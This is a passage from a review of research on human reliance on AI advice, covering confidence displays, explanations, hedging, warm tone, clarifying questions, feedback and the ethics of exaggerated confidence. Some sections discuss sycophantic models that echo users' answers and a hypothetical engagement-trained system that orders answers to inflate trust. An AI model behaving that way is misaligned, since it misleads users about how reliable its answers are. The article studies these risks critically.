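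Gor and colleagues also examined how teams chose when they changed their answers. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave. The table covers 307 decisions in which at least one available answer was right and the team could not adopt an answer shared by both agents.

| Main reason for the choice | Share of decisions | Final answer right |
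|---|---|---|
| The team's own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Choosing by stated confidence was hardly better than choosing at random. Gor and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that these choices were 52.3% accurate. Both figures are uncertain, since the one in the table covers only about 11 decisions.

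However, confidence was probably a poor guide here, because different people had built the agents and 90% from one may not have meant the same as 90% from another. In one example, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept its answer.

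Even a well-calibrated model can be unhelpful when a person disagrees with it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If a person agrees with it on 80 questions and both are right on all of them, the model is right on only 10 of the other 20, where the person has to choose between two answers. Its 90% confidence is accurate overall but too high for those 20 questions. Experimenters who want to know whether a confidence display will help should therefore check separately whether the confidence is accurate when people disagree with the model.

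The quiz teams could also decide whether an agent should answer at all. On the opening questions, any player or agent could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong one could lose the team points. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game.

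Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Gor and colleagues estimate that those teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. Those teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time, usually acting too late. The ninth team was strong but muted its agents too readily and lost points it could have won.

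### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation could help people choose which advice to follow, or it could make all advice more persuasive. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which most explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, although one study of detecting deception found a benefit. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people follow the model more often or less often, regardless of whether it was right.

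The quiz matches suggest why this happens. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and checked which ones predicted whether an answer was right and whether a team would choose it. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, but was a poor predictor of teams' choices. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks. This feature predicted their choices 70% of the time, but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

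In a study by Gor and colleagues, whether an explanation cited specific clues from the question strongly predicted both which answers teams chose and which answers were correct. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such explanations. In one match, a team switched from an answer with 95% confidence to another agent's answer with 80% confidence because it trusted the second agent's citation more, and the second agent was right. However, the study did not assign explanations at random, and agents may have cited clues more often on easier questions.

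In an experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice came with an explanation of how each feature had affected the AI's estimate. They counted "negative consultations", in which someone gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and "positive consultations", in which someone corrected a mistake by following the AI.

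Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and the direct effect of this was that people accepted bad advice less often. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more, in that they considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs went with accepting bad advice more often. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people accepted good advice.

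The experiment shows how an explanation can both help and harm the same person, and why a small average effect may hide two larger, opposing effects. It is weaker evidence that trust caused the harm, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility. People who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, such as being less sure of their own estimates.

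Most experiments show the prediction and the explanation together, so it's hard to know which one changed people's minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this by revealing them in stages within the same decision. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that experimenters should judge support by how well people perform and recover from the AI's errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

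### When trust rises more than accuracy

If explanations don't reliably improve decisions, designers might instead show people whether the model's past advice was right. Daehwan Ahn and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, which reports two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants first predicted on their own whether speed daters would want to meet again, and then did so with an AI's prediction.

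Feedback on outcomes had a larger effect on trust than explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved their estimates toward the AI's, so the change was in reliance. Both feedback and explanations had only modest effects on accuracy. Some people stopped following the AI after a single mistake, while others moved their estimates past the AI's. For example, someone who first gave a couple a 25% chance and then saw the AI's 50% might revise their estimate to 75%, a weight of advice of 2.

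These results date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work with professionals also shows that people can often agree with a model without consistently making better decisions. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical AI, covering MRI scans, X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy. The clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but its effect on the quality of their decisions varied considerably.

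Because agreement includes answers clinicians would have given anyway, Campagner and colleagues also measured how the AI's advice changed their answers. The AI had the most influence on the X-ray decisions. On the MRI scans, clinicians tended to keep their first answers even when the AI was right. The MRI readers scored 6.94 on a measure that compares the odds of wrongly keeping an answer with the odds of switching to a correct one, where 1 would mean the two were equally likely. For those readers, a display that encouraged more switching might have improved decisions, as long as it didn't also lead them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

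## Whether the findings hold for chatbots that answer in words

Most of the experiments described so far showed people a number beside a simple choice. A loan officer who asks a chatbot about an application is more likely to get three paragraphs of advice with no number. The officer has to judge the chatbot's confidence from phrases such as "I think" or "almost certainly", and the length and tone of the answer may also affect that judgment. Designers can change the wording, length and tone, often by adding one line to the model's instructions.

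The earlier results apply to chatbots that answer in words only if people respond to confident and doubtful wording, and if that wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. There is good evidence that people respond to the wording, but much weaker evidence that it reflects the likelihood of a right answer.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers collected in July 2023 from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web themselves.

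One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, the experimenters added a hedge to half the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in an impersonal form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI, which shows how often people reached the AI's answers on their own.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
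|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – | – |
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers. The hedges also made people less keen to use the system, but hardly changed their ratings of its ability and honesty.

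The effects of impersonal hedges on agreement and accuracy were smaller and could have been due to chance. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedges directly, the only significant difference was in people's wish to use the system, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers and 71% of the hedged ones, a larger gap than in the first-person group, where they agreed with 80% and 73%.

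The hedges appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to doubt. They probably helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people with a web search were right 74% of the time. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, the same hedges would probably make its users less accurate.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* draws on this experiment in its design advice. It warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them with their own users.

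### Low, medium and high confidence

People also respond to how confident an answer sounds. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), how often people relied on an answer depended heavily on the phrase introducing it.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
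| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the rates are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in real model answers with the model's own confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

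With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations failed to convey most of the useful information in those probabilities about which answers were wrong.

In a second round, the experimenters instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and it also rose with length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the versions with no reasoning about nine. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with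 no reasoning.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to take its wording more seriously.

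In Steyvers and colleagues' study, matching the wording didn't improve people's own answers to the exam questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The workers who predicted incomes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had the same problem with numerical confidence. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web for an alternative to the AI's answer.

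### Why a hedge is an unreliable signal

In Steyvers and colleagues' second round, the experimenters controlled the wording. A chatbot normally produces its own, and its hedges can be misleading if it uses a phrase differently from people or uses it inconsistently.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the first problem. They combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, each with a probability based on an average of 336 human ratings. "Impossible" is 0%, "toss-up" is 50% and "definite" is 99%. They then asked language models to answer questions using such phrases, and converted the phrases to numbers using the table.

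The numbers were informative in seven of eight combinations of model and task. GPT-4o's phrases predicted its mistakes on science questions better than two standard measures of uncertainty did, but they did worse than chance on grade-school mathematics. Duan and colleagues found that models often use words such as "possible" to express much less doubt than people do.

If people read "possible" as a 40% chance, but a model is right in 70% of the answers where it uses the word, they will reject too many correct answers. Duan and colleagues propose a verbal equivalent of rescaling a model's confidence scores. Their method learns a value for each phrase from the model's record, so "possible" would get a value of about 70%. For rare phrases, it also draws on phrases with similar meanings. A designer could then show the learned value or replace "possible" with a phrase that people read as 70%.

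But the remedy works only if the model uses each phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. The internal confidence behind a phrase *E* is the average over all the sentences that contain it:

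$$\mathrm{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\left(1-\frac{k_s}{K}\right)$$

Here *S* is the number of sentences containing the phrase, *K* is the number of extra answers, and *k<sub>s</sub>* is the number of those answers that contradict sentence *s*. For example, if a model writes "I think" in two sentences, and two of ten extra answers contradict the first sentence and four contradict the second, the value for "I think" is 70%.

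Liu and Cohan calculated these values on one set of questions and checked how well they predicted the model's internal confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from different sets. A user who had learned how much confidence "I think" signals in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge it in answers to another kind.

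Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points. But its internal confidence hardly varied with the phrase it used, so its hedges also did little to help readers decide which sentences to doubt.

Most models seemed to rank phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and only 0.27 without them. A hedge from this model may be a reason for some doubt, but whether it uses "probably" or "perhaps" does not reliably indicate how much.

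This measure of internal confidence is also limited, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Even so, the results support basing the chatbot's wording on a measured probability, as Steyvers and colleagues did, rather than letting the chatbot choose its own hedges.

### Warm and agreeable answers

A chatbot's tone can affect how people use its answers even when the tone doesn't indicate how confident the chatbot is. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Half of its prepared answers were wrong. One group got the answers in a neutral tone, and the other got the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" A browser extension recorded which other websites participants opened.

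| Outcome | Effect of the warm chatbot |
|---|---|
| Rated warmth | 5.7, compared with 4.8 for the neutral chatbot |
| Agreement with wrong answers | about twice the odds (p = 0.03) |
| Agreement with right answers | about 1.9 times the odds (p = 0.06) |
| Use of websites other than AI tools | no reliable difference (p = 0.50) |
| Accuracy across all questions | no reliable difference (p = 0.23) |

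Doubling the odds means that if half the people would have accepted a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about two thirds would accept it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase in agreement with wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, so warmth seems to have made people follow the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy could stay about the same because the chatbot was right half the time, and someone who rejected its wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong options.

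Yazan and colleagues treated trust in chatbots as a characteristic of each participant, so their experiment did not test whether warmth increased trust. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, and less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

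Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with what its user already believes. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where the answers did not depend on the participant's opinion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that sycophancy reinforces what users believe and discourages them from evaluating answers critically. They see it as part of a wider problem in which people mistake a polished style for reliable knowledge.

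Sycophancy could lower joint accuracy by removing useful disagreement. The invented loan officer is right 60% of the time alone and 69% of the time with advice. Suppose the officer now states an opinion first, and the model switches to the officer's answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed, whether or not its own answer was right. If the officer otherwise behaves as before, half the benefit of the advice disappears and joint accuracy falls to 64.5%. The officer might still rate this model higher because it agrees more often. Amin and colleagues assume no such loss when they argue for agreeing with people where those people feel certain.

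Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. The experimenters used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's mistake, so some participants may have seen it before. If so, the chatbot would have seemed to confirm something they already believed. This suggests that sycophantic chatbots could be risky, because they would confirm people's false beliefs more often.

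### Clarifying questions

Many chatbots now ask the user a question or two before answering. This should make the answer more useful, but it may also make people check it less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and room for personal preference. One group answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation, while the other got a recommendation immediately.

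Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a self-installation option that would take two weeks.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
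| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the difference in trust ratings was not. A designer would therefore count the questions as a success if they measured only satisfaction, but would see no effect if they measured only trust.

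Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions did not make people better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences, presumably because the recommendation already suited them.

The questions also seem to have drawn attention away from mistakes in the part of the decision they covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the mistake was in the part the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the other part. The exchange may have made that part feel settled, or people may skim a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. Zheng and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because the chatbot always used the preferences it had asked for.

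People often kept the faulty paragraph because they didn't notice the mistake, but that doesn't explain every case. They kept it 92% of the time when they later reported noticing nothing wrong, and 24% of the time when they reported noticing the problem. People could find the experiment's mistakes by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. Clarifying questions may therefore matter less for factual errors, which few people catch anyway.

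### Sources, inconsistencies and omissions

Sources let people check an answer without relying on the chatbot's wording. Zheng and colleagues cite a later experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on chatbot answers, while sources helped people reject wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Links to sources can reassure people who don't open them. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants reported using the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. Others read the links and rejected an answer because it seemed to contradict them.

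Contradictions within an answer are another reason people doubt it. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used chatbots daily read long answers about people, historical events and science, and highlighted anything they doubted. One participant noticed that an answer described an observation in 1054 and later gave 1968 as the date of first detection. Participants also grew suspicious of very specific details, densely packed facts and vague explanations. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt a whole passage without being able to point to a particular claim.

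This suspicion of detail seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident. The instructions may explain the difference, since Mei and colleagues asked people to look for doubtful passages. Someone reading an answer for their own purposes may not look for problems.

Long answers also make confidence harder to display, because one paragraph can contain both well-supported and doubtful claims. Mei and colleagues built a tool that picks out the passages most worth checking, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do next. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to check an answer, participants checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with the tool than with ordinary confidence cues. The test was small, but it suggests that people need more help than just having doubtful text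 marked.

People can't tell from an answer's hedges, sources or contradictions that it has left something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. The advice was GPT-4 text with a key step removed by the experimenters. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but often missed that step.

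In the second of their two experiments, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. The advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. This differs from the usual trade-off in experiments where the model gives numbers, in which people weigh their own confidence against the model's. When people can copy the AI's text into their own work, they may feel more capable while also copying its gaps.

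### What records of real conversations show

Participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, and most saw far more wrong answers than a current chatbot would give. Records of real conversations avoid both problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two public collections. For answers that made a checkable claim, a language model classified the replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

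Users checked or challenged 29% of these answers. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The word-matching program that found these appeals was imprecise, and the collections do not preserve every source that users saw. Even allowing for the imprecision, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority were at least ten times as common as web addresses, so answers that sounded well sourced often gave readers no link to open.

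Hedges were only weakly associated with what users did next. When an answer contained one, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked hedged answers more but challenged them less, perhaps because a user fixing a problem treats "this might be the cause" as an invitation to ask more. Features of the answer predicted the type of user reply only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted it a little better, with an AUC of 0.59.

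These associations do not show what hedges cause, because a chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, where users might challenge the answers anyway. The records also do not show whether an answer was right, so a challenge could be a good correction or a mistake. A user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and carried on would count as accepting the answer without checking it. The analysis excludes users who left without replying, although some may have left because they did not believe the answer.

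The records are better evidence of how much people vary in how often they question chatbots. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split when they tracked the browsing of 199 participants, of whom 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no reliable difference to whether people looked. An average effect of hedges or warmth may therefore describe few users, since someone who always checks hardly needs a hedge and someone who never checks may ignore it.

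## What happens over repeated use and when people learn the output was altered

A loan officer may use the same model for years, but most experiments on altered outputs lasted a single session, and many never told participants which answers were right. If a designer exaggerates the model's confidence, an officer who uses it for longer may work out that the figures are too high and stop following them, and may also feel deceived.

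### How feedback can undo an overstatement

Suppose a model displays 90% confidence on a group of cases in which it is right only 70% of the time. An officer working alone is right in 60% of these cases but feels 78% sure. The officer would ignore the model if it displayed its true accuracy of 70%, but follows it when it displays 90%, so the officer's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

Then the outcomes come in, and three in ten of the "90%" answers turn out to be wrong. If the officer at first gives the displayed figure as much weight as ten past cases, nine of them right, then after *t* new cases the officer's estimate of the model's accuracy is

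$$\frac{9 + 0.7\,t}{10 + t}$$

This falls to 80% after 10 cases and 78% after 15. The officer then goes back to deciding alone, and accuracy returns to 60%.

The same outcomes could also teach the officer that their own answers are wrong four times in ten. An officer who learned both facts would follow the model even if it displayed the accurate figure of 70%, so the exaggeration would be unnecessary. Feedback therefore removes the benefit only if people learn about the model's mistakes faster than about their own.

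People can learn to correct a model's stated confidence. In the *Learning to Trust* experiment, participants saw an AI's stated confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and immediately found out whether it was. With practice, they adjusted both their overall trust in the AI and how much weight they gave to differences in its confidence. The paper suggests that designers could then tolerate more miscalibration. But people can also learn to correct confidence that has been deliberately overstated. Participants had only the confidence figure to consider, so an officer reading a whole application might learn more slowly.

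### How slowly beliefs change

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly people learn how accurate an AI is. Each of 240 US adults did ten grammar checks, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order. A simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. For each problem, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

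The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would require:

$$\Delta = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the Bayesian estimate before that outcome, *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far, and *n*<sub>0</sub> is the weight of the person's starting belief, measured in past cases. To estimate *n*<sub>0</sub>, the researchers asked people what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. If someone's starting belief is 50% and has the weight of nine past cases, one right answer should raise it by 5 percentage points.

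On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. If each step were half the proper size, the loan officer in the example would need more than 50 cases, instead of 15, to stop trusting the overstated figure.

That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure probably overstates how responsive people were, because it leaves out every case in which they didn't react. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

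People were more likely to change their reported estimates of the AI's accuracy when the outcome was further from what they expected. An overstatement might therefore keep its effect through several failures and then lose much of it at once. Even people who changed their estimates at least once ended up an average of 21 points away from the AI's actual accuracy.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since someone who knows little about an AI could reasonably take success at one task as weak evidence about another. But the carry-over misled people in this experiment, and it could also mislead people who use one chatbot for many purposes. If a designer exaggerates the chatbot's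 confidence on tasks it does well, users may follow it more on tasks it does poorly.

### When the mistakes come

People's trust may depend on when a model makes mistakes as well as how many it makes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Most saw the AI make one mistake, always a false alarm about a harmless image, and the rest saw none. After the last image, all participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

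| Kind of mistake | At the start | At a random point | At the end | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe mistake at the end. It was 0.85 points lower than with no mistake in the military setting and 0.55 points lower in the social-media setting, though the latter drop was not statistically significant.

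The evidence that timing matters is weaker. A severe mistake lowered trust by 0.26 points more at the end than at the start, but the two groups in the last column differed by 0.14 points even though neither saw a mistake. When the researchers left out the groups with no mistakes, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe mistakes became inconclusive (p = 0.08). People rated their trust immediately after the final image, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of a late mistake would last until the next day.

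Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this pattern by putting accurate or confident answers at the end of a session. A system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do the same without anyone intending it. The experiment tested neither possibility. If either happened, a calibration check would not catch it, because calibration error does not depend on the order of the answers. Freel and colleagues recommend tamper-proof records that keep outputs in their original order and preserve past mistakes.

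### People's own confidence drifts towards the model's

A model's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. People worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second round, they gave their own answer and confidence, then saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Half the participants learned the right answer after every case.

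The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's average confidence. The table shows how much this gap had shrunk since the first round, in standard deviations.

| Feedback | Second round, with the AI | Third round, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| After every case | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Without feedback, most of the change in people's confidence remained after the advice stopped, at least until the end of the session. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%, so those whose confidence rose towards 80% became more overconfident. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round, with a correlation of 0.17, but by the third round the correlation was close to zero. This is a problem for any system that uses people's confidence to choose what to show them or whether to let them make the decision.

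The experiment can't show how much of the drift the AI caused, because it had no group without an AI and none with a less confident one. Practice alone may have made people surer of themselves. Practice would not explain why some people who began above the AI's confidence moved down towards it, but that may have happened because people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on a second.

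If the AI did cause the drift in people's confidence, even an accurate display has this side effect, because this AI was close to calibrated. Biswas and colleagues found that people let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, but less often when they were confident in themselves. An overstated display could increase people's belief in the AI but also raise their confidence in themselves even further, which might weaken the display's influence. Li and colleagues suggest that an AI express lower confidence to overconfident people, which fits the earlier finding that a cautious display improved people's later judgments of blood cells.

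### What happens to confident advisers

Psychologists studied the same problem with human advisers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with advice from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident (95% on average) or unsure (30%). The adviser was also either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

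| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence improved the reputation of an accurate adviser and damaged that of an inaccurate one. Influence fell less than reputation did. On five further photographs, people whose adviser had been wrong five times in a row still moved 54% of the way towards the advice, compared with 84% for those whose adviser had always been right. The adviser's earlier confidence made no reliable difference to how far people moved.

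In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants learned after every photograph how accurate the adviser was, some never did, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize draw. The table gives the weight of advice, where 1 means moving all the way to the adviser's estimate.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
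| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong.

People also checked confident advisers less. When they had to pay for feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. This weakens the argument that users will eventually notice when a model exaggerates its confidence, because the exaggeration may discourage them from checking. The fact-checkers in an earlier experiment similarly spent less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certain.

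These advisers were much worse than a model that displays 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. With such a model, the damage to credibility would probably be smaller and take longer to appear. It could take longest in fields such as lending, where feedback is slow.

### Whether altering confidence is deceptive

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their altered display can mislead users, and they don't propose it for practical use. But they defend the idea as a possible "nudge" for people who would not otherwise understand what a figure such as 70% implies. They argue that designers could use the method if they had an accurate enough model of how people respond.

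Their defence is that an accurate figure can also leave someone with a false belief. In Xu and Dean's example, a loan manager treats an accurate 80% as 67%, but would treat a displayed 94% as 80%. If deception means knowingly causing a false belief, a designer who understands the manager's error and still shows 80% seems hardly more honest than one who shows 94%.

This is a good argument for correcting a misreading, though the manager would still have a false belief about what the model had estimated. It doesn't justify exaggeration that works by making people too sure. In that case, the false belief itself changes their minds, and much of the gain in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments may have come this way.

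Disclosure can undo even an honest correction. If the manager learns that 94% stands for 80%, they can convert it back and will then treat it as 67% again. A vaguer notice might preserve the effect, but people may react badly to it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that a warning about overstated confidence lowered trust in the model's predictions without improving decisions. People might react differently to a correction made for their benefit, since that warning described a fault. A designer can avoid the problem by changing the format. "Above the bank's 80% threshold" may lead the manager to the right decision, and it remains true after the manager learns why the designer chose it.

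Agreeing in advance to see adjusted figures, without knowing the size of each adjustment, would answer part of an officer's objection. But the officer can't consent for everyone else who relies on the number. An auditor who finds "94%" in the loan file will take it literally, and an applicant has an interest in how the bank reached its decision. The bank could at least record the original estimate beside the adjusted one.

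Differences between users are harder to deal with if everyone sees the same adjustment. Suppose 70 of 100 officers treat 80% as 68%, as in the probability-weighting example, and the other 30 read it correctly. Displaying 91% corrects the 70 but misleads the 30, whose estimates are now 11 points too high. The average error falls from 8.4 points to 3.3. Some designers may accept that tradeoff, but they can no longer say that the altered figure only corrects false beliefs.

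A separate adjustment for each user would reduce this problem, but it would have to change as people learned. Users also start with different expectations. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected the AI to be about 8 points more accurate before seeing any of its answers.

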